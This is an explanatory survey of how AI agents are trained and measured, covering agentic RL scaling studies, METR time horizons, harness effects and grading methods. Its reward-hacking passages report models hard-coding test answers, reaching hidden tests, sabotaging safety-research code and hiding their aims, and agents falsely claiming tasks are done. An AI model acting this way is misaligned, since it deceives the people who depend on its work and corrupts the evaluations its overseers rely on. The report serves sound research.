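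Developers of the leading American models have published much less about their training. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the training stages, the number of environments or the reward formula. Anthropic and Google have also made the general direction of their work clear without publishing a complete recipe. There are signs that developers share some practices. The GLM-5 team credits Anthropic's documentation with introducing reasoning between tool calls, and notes that Claude models also keep their earlier reasoning in the record. But these are features customers can observe, and developers could produce them with quite different training.

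## What controlled experiments show about training for action

A model a hundredth of GLM-5's size is small enough to train several times, so researchers can change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and measure the difference. Such experiments can show how quickly ability grows with practice, whether it carries over to unfamiliar tools, and whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or makes a model use its existing ability more reliably. All three questions matter for the claim that agents are a step toward general intelligence.

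### How gains grow with data

Developers plan pre-training with scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller experiments that predict how a model's errors fall as it is trained on more text. These laws measure data by the number of tokens. An agent's practice is harder to measure with a single number, because a developer can add environments, tasks, or attempts at the same tasks.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the three separately. They trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and increased one ingredient 32-fold while the other two stayed fixed. For each ingredient they fitted the curve

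L = K·D^(−α) + L∞.

Here L is the error, defined as −log p, where p is the share of test tasks that the model solves. D is the amount of the ingredient, K is a constant, and L∞ is the error that remains no matter how large D gets. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks as D grows. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's results on mathematics and code, including figures for synthetic data from one typical generation method per ingredient.

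| Ingredient | Exponent α | Removable error left after doubling | Value of a synthetic item, in real items | Synthetic items per real item before results suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 75% | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 84% | 0.54 | about 3 |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 93% | 0.34 | 1.4 |

To halve the removable error, a developer would need about 5 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks or, if the curve continues that far, more than 500 times as many attempts. Adding environments helped most, followed by adding tasks and then attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of task. Because the exact exponents varied, He and colleagues claim only this order. They also found that extra tasks helped very little when the model had few environments to practise in.

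"Environment" has a narrow meaning in these figures. For mathematics and code, every environment was a variant of one Python tool, differing for example in whether it remembered earlier commands. For software repair, websites and apps, the researchers could also vary the "world", meaning the software project, site or app itself. The exponent for worlds was 0.44, compared with 0.28 for variants of the same world, which is about the same as for tasks. In the clearest test, they kept the number of software environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one project with 8 variants of each of 8 projects. Success on projects absent from training rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. The exponent for new problems in the same world was only 0.07. An agent that has practised on one invoicing program would therefore probably learn more from a second program than from many more problems in the first.

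The fourth column of the table gives the value when half the data is synthetic. A hundred real environments plus a hundred synthetic ones are worth about 171 real ones. The last column gives the ratio at which success falls 5% below the level the model reaches with the same total amount of real data. He and colleagues suggest that synthetic environments hold up best because they consist of code, and running code exposes many of its errors. A synthetic trajectory relies only on the judgement of the model that wrote it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

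The best way to spend a budget depends on prices as well as exponents. A synthetic environment cost about $4.10 and a synthetic task $0.18, so tasks can be the better purchase when the alternative is another variant of a familiar environment. The researchers used their scaling laws and these prices to plan a larger training run, and predicted that a 14-billion-parameter model would solve 51.7% of the test tasks. It solved 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when they spent nearly the whole budget on repeated attempts. The prediction was good for a formula fitted to smaller runs. But the plan called for 500 distinct environments and their generator could make only 384, so they had to reuse some designs. Their 128 software environments also came from just 11 projects, whereas the GLM-5 team drew on thousands, and the trend may change between those scales.

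Much of the public practice data has little variety. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, examined three public datasets, ToolLLM, ToolACE and Nemotron. Over 75% of the tools, and in some cases over 90%, only look something up. In over 90% of the samples, the longest chain of tool calls in which each depends on an earlier one had a length of two or less. The researchers describe these samples as limited to simple retrieval or to tasks without dependencies between tools, which is slightly too strong because the count includes short chains. An agent trained on such data would rarely practise anything like the invoicing repair, where each command followed from the last.

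Shi and colleagues then built their own data from the code of real tool servers, planning tasks around long chains of dependent calls. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base by imitation on 7,000 samples from each source. On customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, the model solved 46.5% after training on their data, 25.4% after Nemotron and none after either of the other two. The scores were closer on a basic test of multi-turn tool use, at 37.0% with their data and 35.0% with Nemotron, and Nemotron did better on one part of a third test. A thousand of their samples trained the model about as well as 3,400 from Nemotron. Their data differed from Nemotron in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of chain length. But when they split their own dataset by chain length, the half with longer chains gave better results.

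More data brings diminishing returns in imitation too. In *NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026), training on trajectories from 3,600 tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test, from 22.5% to 52.0%. With 43,200 tasks, twelve times as many, the score was 6.4 points higher, at 58.4%. However, the larger set had only one trajectory per task, while the smaller one had more than two.

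Most of these models are far smaller than the ones usually discussed in the debate about AGI. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the few comparisons across a wide range of sizes. The researchers recorded the sequences of tools that agents had used and generated training tasks from them. Averaged over seven tests of long tool-use tasks, a 35-billion-parameter model rose from 23.0 to 41.0 points, and GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, rose from 44.6 to 56.6. The larger model gained less, but its 12-point gain is still large, so this training can help strong models as well as weak ones. Reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points to the smaller model's gain from imitation.

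### Whether the skill transfers

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice with one set of tools teaches a model something more general about acting, by training models on tools that didn't exist. A language model invented about 15,000 tasks, each with its own small set of tools, and another model simulated both the tools' output and the user. The instructions deliberately left out important details, so the agent had to ask for them. For example, the user might report that a checkout page was failing without mentioning that a new version had just gone live. The researchers then tested the agents on nearly 100 unfamiliar tools in areas such as airlines, share trading and vehicle control. Their models with 8 to 14 billion parameters outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model on several of these tests.

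That is real transfer to new tools, but in a fairly familiar situation. In one of the two test collections, as in training, the agent must talk with a simulated user to complete the task. Lyu and colleagues also report gains in mathematics and web search, which they count as outside the training domain. But they had added 4,000 mathematics and search problems to the training, so these gains can't be attributed to the invented tools alone.

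*daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained and tested a model on less similar tasks. It used the history of nine software projects, linking up to five successive changes that served the same goal. GLM-4.6 worked through these chains, carrying its own earlier edits, including any mistakes, into the next stage. The researchers kept 239 good trajectories, which averaged 116 tool calls, and trained GLM-4.6 on them. Its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many kinds of tools, rose by 47%, a relative gain that would take a model from 20% to about 29%. Because GLM-4.6 had produced the trajectories itself, the improvement did not come from copying a stronger model. Practice at one kind of long task seems to have helped with others, perhaps because they all require the agent to keep to a goal and repair earlier errors.

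Researchers call test tasks "held-out" whether they are similar to the training tasks or very different from them. In the study by He and colleagues, the software tests used projects that the model had never practised on, while the web tests used new tasks on the same kinds of sites. Zhao and colleagues made terminal tasks for a terminal test and office tasks for an office test. Their results show that the method of making tasks works in both fields, but not whether practice in one helps with the other. Researchers have done the least testing on tasks that are very different from the training tasks, which matter most for AGI.

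Harnesses raise the same problem. The Polar figures that Lambert cites suggest that a model can fail in one harness at repairs it can make in another. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same training tasks through three harnesses, keeping each one's instructions, memory and error handling, and report that this variety improved results. They also found that some failures came from broken tools, impossible tasks or faulty checkers rather than from the agent. After three rounds of fixes to these components, with the same set of tasks and number of attempts, scores on three tests rose by 3.65 to 5.25 points. Some apparent limits on agents' learning may therefore come from flaws in the training setup.

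Training for action can also affect tasks that involve no tools. After imitation training, Shi and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary written questions. Most of the agentic datasets improved its scores on school mathematics and other reasoning tests, but all of them lowered its scores on two tests that depend heavily on knowledge. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that using RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search neither improved nor worsened its mathematics. Both before and after training, the model solved 84 of 100 problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. This result doesn't support the idea that learning to act automatically improves reasoning, though they trained on only 200 search questions, and a larger effect might need more practice.

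### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A model whose success rate doubles from 30% to 60% may have learned to solve new problems. It may also have become consistent at problems that it used to solve half the time. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

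pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If training raises the 2% to 60%, pass@1 improves thirtyfold, while pass@100 rises only from 87% to nearly 100%. Training has mainly made the model more reliable if the untrained version catches up as the number of attempts grows, but if the trained version stays ahead, it can apparently do something the untrained one can't.

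Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, applied this kind of analysis to models trained in fields such as mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute. They found that the base model could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. As training continued, the range of problems that the model could solve at all often narrowed. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from a teacher model's examples, however, could introduce new ways of reasoning and extend the range of problems the model could solve.

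This result is unsurprising, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Reinforcement can only strengthen something the model has already done. Reinforcing a method that works also makes other methods less likely, including some that would have solved a different problem. A teacher's examples, by contrast, can contain steps that the student would never have tried.

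Agents might be different because they get new information between steps. Zhai and colleagues tested this with questions such as what nationality a film's director is, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one with GRPO and the other by imitating correct searches. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

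| Type of problem | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the trained model did slightly worse with a single attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%) but did better from around four attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern for mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL can extend what an agent is able to do when a task requires combining steps.

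The evidence for this conclusion is thin. After RL, the model gained five dependent-search problems and lost one. If those six changes had been coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The untrained model may also be able to solve a problem it failed 64 times, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. The researchers' own analysis suggests that RL shifted probability among strategies the model already had. Their comparison with imitation is more convincing, since the RL model solved nine dependent-search problems that the imitation model didn't, and the reverse happened only once. But the imitation examples came from annotations that marked the relevant pages, and the model trained on them tried far fewer different searches, so better examples might have done less harm.

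In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents crossed a frozen lake in a simple grid game, wrote programs, called tools and queried databases. The models trained with RL beat the untrained ones however many attempts the researchers allowed, but only when each attempt could run for enough steps. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the normal step limit and with the full limit.

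| Task | Quarter limit: before RL | Quarter limit: after RL | Full limit: before RL | Full limit: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Programming | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Tool calls | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Database queries | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

To find out why, the researchers put the trained and untrained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations and scored each one's next action. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid-game situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, however, it chose the better action about two-thirds of the time. When the models continued from these mistakes, the trained one finished 38.5% of the programming tasks and the untrained one finished 22.9%. RL had not improved the agent at every step, but it had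 made it better at recovering from mistakes, which an agent has little chance to do when few steps are left.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained model's individual actions were fairly likely under the untrained model, but its complete sequences of actions were far more likely under the trained model. This helps explain how RL could raise pass@k without new kinds of action. Suppose a task requires 30 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in 800 attempts, and would probably fail all of 64 attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task about once in five attempts. A researcher who counts finished tasks would see a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at each step. Better recovery from mistakes has a similar effect, because a wrong step no longer ruins the attempt.

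The disagreement depends partly on whether one measures individual steps or whole tasks. RL seems mostly to reorganise what a model has already learned. This makes the model more consistent on short problems, and on long tasks it can produce results that the model would almost never have reached before RL. Whether RL teaches new skills or only combines existing ones doesn't matter to a company that wants its software repaired. It matters more for forecasts, because if RL only combines them, the base model still limits what an agent can learn from practice.

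An experiment on factual memory supports the view that RL improves access to knowledge a model already has. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on obscure facts that it couldn't recall. They then tested it on other facts, which were common in web text but which it had failed to recall in three tries before training. Its accuracy on these facts rose from 0% to 10.1%, while training it to imitate correct answers to the same training questions raised accuracy to only about 1%. The training data didn't include the test facts, so the model must already have stored them in some form. Most of the gain came from repeatedly generating new attempts with the latest version of the model and learning from the correct ones. This was not an agent task, but agentic RL uses the same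 process of trial and selection.

### Reward hacking and other side effects

A reward based only on the outcome can unintentionally change other behaviour. In the programming experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the score for finished tasks rose throughout training while the average quality of single steps fell. A habit of trying something and repairing it later is harmless in a sandbox but dangerous for an agent that transfers money, because it may be unable to reverse the transfer. The researchers largely prevented the decline by varying the step limit during training and telling the model how many steps remained. With a quarter of the normal limit, the 8-billion-parameter model then solved 45.5% of the programming tasks instead of 31.5%, and it did as well as before with the full limit. The decline therefore came from the training setup and was not an unavoidable result of learning to act.

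Reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, is a more serious side effect. The invoicing agent could do this by adding a line that returns 2 March whenever the invoice date is 31 January 2025. The test would pass and the attempt would earn the full reward, although the table of month lengths would still be wrong. Training would then make the trick more likely next time, even if the agent had no wish to deceive.

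In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat in coding environments, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments where they knew such cheats were possible. These environments had been used to train Anthropic's Claude models. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code intended for AI safety research and by hiding its aims while appearing cooperative. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

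This is also a form of transfer. A narrow lesson about passing tests changed the model's behaviour in situations very different from its training, which most of the experiments on useful skills haven't shown. The researchers had made cheating unusually easy to discover, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training has this effect. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. This is probably because the model no longer associated cheating with breaking the rules in general. To remove the cheating itself, a developer would need better checkers.

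## What tests of agents measure

A test of agents needs a reliable checker just as much as training does. It also needs suitable tasks and a harness to run the model in. Changing any of these can move a score as much as a better model would. Test scores are still the main evidence that agents are improving. The most influential measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

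### How METR calculates a time horizon

A coding test score of, say, 60% is hard to relate to people's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which instead expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

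METR measures the length of a task by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

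The original suite had 170 tasks, which took people from one second to 16 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score it. A task must also be hard to split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault.

METR then runs the model several times on every task, currently six, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

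p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p(t) is 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. This gives β = 1.386/3.42 ≈ 0.405 per doubling, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.5. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the curve predicts a success rate of 1/(1 + e^(−0.405 × 2.27)), or about 71%.

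People often misread a model's time horizon. It is measured in the time people take to do the tasks, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so it doesn't show how long an agent can work without help. A model can also complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from a research institute that republishes the figures, describes a model's value as based on the longest task it can complete, but the curve for Opus 4.5 puts its chance of success on a 16-hour task at 33%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may also be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

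### What the shape of the curve implies

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of why agents fail more often at longer tasks. In his model an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Under this model, the horizon at any level of reliability can be calculated from the 50% horizon without fitting a slope. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, compared with 27 minutes on METR's curve.

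| Task length in human time | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

The 80% figure is a point on METR's fitted curve, not a raw measurement. But the gap is large, and it means that Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than a constant error rate would predict.

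The most likely reason is that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. It always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others, so the difference comes from the kinds of work it can do rather than from random slips. A longer horizon may therefore reflect a wider range of work the model can do, as well as fewer errors per minute. Recovery from mistakes would also flatten the curve, because an agent that can undo a bad edit doesn't face a fixed chance of failing the whole task at every step. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved this ability to recover. One model's results don't refute Ord's account for agents in general, but they show that it's unsafe to calculate reliability from the 50% figure alone.

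The choice of curve matters most to people who need an agent to succeed nearly every time. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's curve, extended that far, implies about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an even more sensitive calculation. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model's horizon can be defined as the task length at which it becomes less reliable than people. When the two reliability curves have nearly the same slope, a tiny change in either can move the point where they cross enormously. The 444 billion minutes in the title is more than 800,000 years, and nobody should take it as a measurement of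 Claude.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The table gives some of the results. The table's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote shortly after she joined METR.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
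|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

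In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures in the table are somewhat too high. Even with this correction, the horizon grew from a few minutes to most of a working day or more in three years.

The rate of growth is less certain than the growth. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released since 2019, and suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR later compared its two suites over different periods:

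| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. For the shorter periods, progress looks faster on the new suite, mostly because of the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR attributes the shift to a slightly different distribution of task difficulty and considers the new suite an improvement overall.

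Extending the trend makes these differences very large. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the time horizon would reach about 18 hours after one year if it doubled every 207 days, and about 92 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The 89-day figure deserves less confidence than the long-run figure because it covers a short period and few models, and METR published no interval for it. However, the long-run figure may be out of date if progress has accelerated.

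Doublings of the time horizon are also not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. So an improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

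GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. Part of the growth since 2024 was therefore in the region where extra minutes added little difficulty, so the short doubling time for that period probably makes progress look faster than it was. This doesn't apply to the growth from one hour to twelve, which lies beyond that region.

### Why the measurement broke down

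By early 2026, METR's suite was too easy for the best models. METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails, as well as tasks it mostly completes, to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. If a model solves most of these long tasks, the length at which it succeeds half the time is near or past the end of the suite, where there is almost no data to constrain the fitted curve.

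The result for Opus 4.6 shows how much this reduces precision. Its interval begins at 5.3 hours, which is the central estimate for Opus 4.5. Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing their separate intervals overstates the uncertainty about which is better, but not the uncertainty about how long a task Opus 4.6 can do. Cotra wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

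In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. The model cheated so much that its result depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In some cases, the model found ways to get at hidden tests or answers. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often the model cheats, so the rate isn't purely a property of the model.

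| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures, which is right for a customer who asked for a repair and didn't get it. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting the attempts as successes measures skill at finding faults in tests. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

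METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but METR was using a trend that its own tests had helped to establish in place of a test result. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

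METR has responded by writing longer and less tidy tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

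Two of the new tasks were very unlike software repair. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth asking, and the people who give agents tasks usually make that decision for them. But these two tasks are a small and rather specialised sample of judgement, and the researchers who marked the designs have demanding standards for their own field. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and that much more research is needed.

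### Separating the model from its harness

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with a widely used framework called Inspect. To check the effect, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer estimated time horizon in Inspect (164 minutes compared with 122), but the difference was well within the margin of error. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had almost identical horizons in both. Switching between these two general-purpose harnesses therefore had only a small effect on this test.

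The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. In this test an agent enters an unfamiliar game-like environment and has to work out from its own actions how the environment behaves and what the goal is. People can solve every environment. The best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026.

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, it scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which runs models from all developers the same way, and 99.9% on the same day in an adapter that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The weights were the same, so the additional 37 percentage points came from the harness. GLM-5's score on difficult web searches had risen by more than 20 points for a similar reason.

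Both numbers are useful, but for different purposes. For a company that buys Astra together with OpenAI's context management, 99.9% is the closer estimate of what the combination can do. Someone comparing Astra with another developer's model should use 62.7%, as ARC Prize does, because otherwise part of the difference would come from OpenAI's better software around the model.

The model clearly improved as well. OpenAI's context management can't explain the 62.7%, which is far above any leading model's score six months earlier. It is harder to establish how much of that improvement would carry over to other tasks. Astra may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, which is what Chollet means by intelligence, or its training may have included practice on similar games. Keeping the test's environments private prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still build thousands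 of similar ones.

OpenAI described the test as saturated. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. This fits how the foundation has used its tests, which target abilities that come easily to people and have been difficult for AI. Failing such a test is good evidence that an AI still lacks something people have, but passing it doesn't show that nothing else is missing.

### Full success and partial credit

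Scores also depend on whether a test gives credit for incomplete work. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) created tasks in software and research, each with five requirements. They recorded both the share of requirements that an agent met and whether it met all five. An agent that met four of the five would score 80% on the first measure and zero on the second.

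The same improvement can look very different under the two methods. For illustration, the next table assumes that an agent has the same chance of meeting each requirement and that the five results are independent.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average partial credit | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |

An improvement from 40% to 50% barely changes the rate of full success, but equally large improvements near the top make that rate appear to jump suddenly. Partial credit shows steady progress throughout, but it can overstate what an agent has achieved. An agent that opens the right program, loads the right file and then enters a wrong figure in the accounts may earn most of the marks for work that the company has to do again.

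In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) use a checklist of this kind to grade agents that operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. They chose 200 programs by estimating how much economic activity depends on each, then set them up with realistic data such as medical scans or business records. Their hardest test has one task for each program, and many tasks require more than 500 steps. A separate model that can interpret images checks a record of the agent's work against a list of weighted sub-tasks, with access to information the agent doesn't have, such as the true location of a tumour.

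The best of the leading models fully completed only 27.5% of these tasks. That figure doesn't show whether the agent nearly finished the remaining tasks or did nothing useful on them. Aggarwal and colleagues found that agents often stopped early and claimed to be done. When a second model reviewed the work and listed what was still missing, the pass rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, or five more tasks out of 200. This suggests that at least some failed attempts were close to completion. It is also another case in which a score rose without any change to the tested model's weights.

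### Whether tests of agents measure something new

If agentic ability is a separate step toward general intelligence, ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning shouldn't predict it very well. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do. The motive was practical, because running one model through a test of agents can cost thousands of dollars and take days, while most ordinary questions need only one reply.

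They used 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and four tests of agents. One, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools. The other three cover software work: SWE-bench Verified, a version with screenshots, and a test in which the agent writes tests for existing faults. From 19 ordinary tests they selected 100 questions whose results best matched the models' agentic scores. The prediction for a model is a weighted sum,

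ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where each x is the model's result on one question and each w is a weight that the researchers fitted to the other models. They left out one model at a time, selected the questions and fitted the weights without it, and then predicted its score.

| Test of agents | Average error, percentage points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
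| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictions put all the models in the right order, and guessing would get half of the pairs right. The predictions are therefore good, and they cost less than 1% as much as the full tests. They are also evidence against acting being an entirely separate ability, since among these models, those that do better on ordinary questions are generally better agents too.

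The prediction for SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than its small error suggests. A low error combined with a modest correlation usually means that the models' scores were close together, so even a crude guess would have been nearly right. SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, yet 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted it test the understanding of images. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the basic coding questions, so those questions did little to separate them. Stronger models happened to be better at the visual puzzles, which made the puzzles useful predictors even though repairing software doesn't involve solving them.

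That limits what the study can show about training. All 14 models are recent, and developers had trained many of them for agentic work, which tends to improve along with a new model's other abilities. To show whether ordinary ability is enough, the sample would need a model with excellent ordinary scores and no agentic training. The Codex experiment that Lambert cites gives a reason to doubt that it is enough, since a set of visual puzzles would be unlikely to reveal what a model gains from practice in an unfamiliar harness. Song and colleagues tested all the models in a single harness, and they warn that their predictions may be less accurate for models designed or trained in substantially different ways.

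A test of agents probably measures both general ability, which cheaper tests also measure, and skill at using tools over many steps in a particular harness. General ability explains much of the difference between today's leading models. The more specific skill matters when a developer changes how it trains a model, which is when someone most needs to run the full agent test.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

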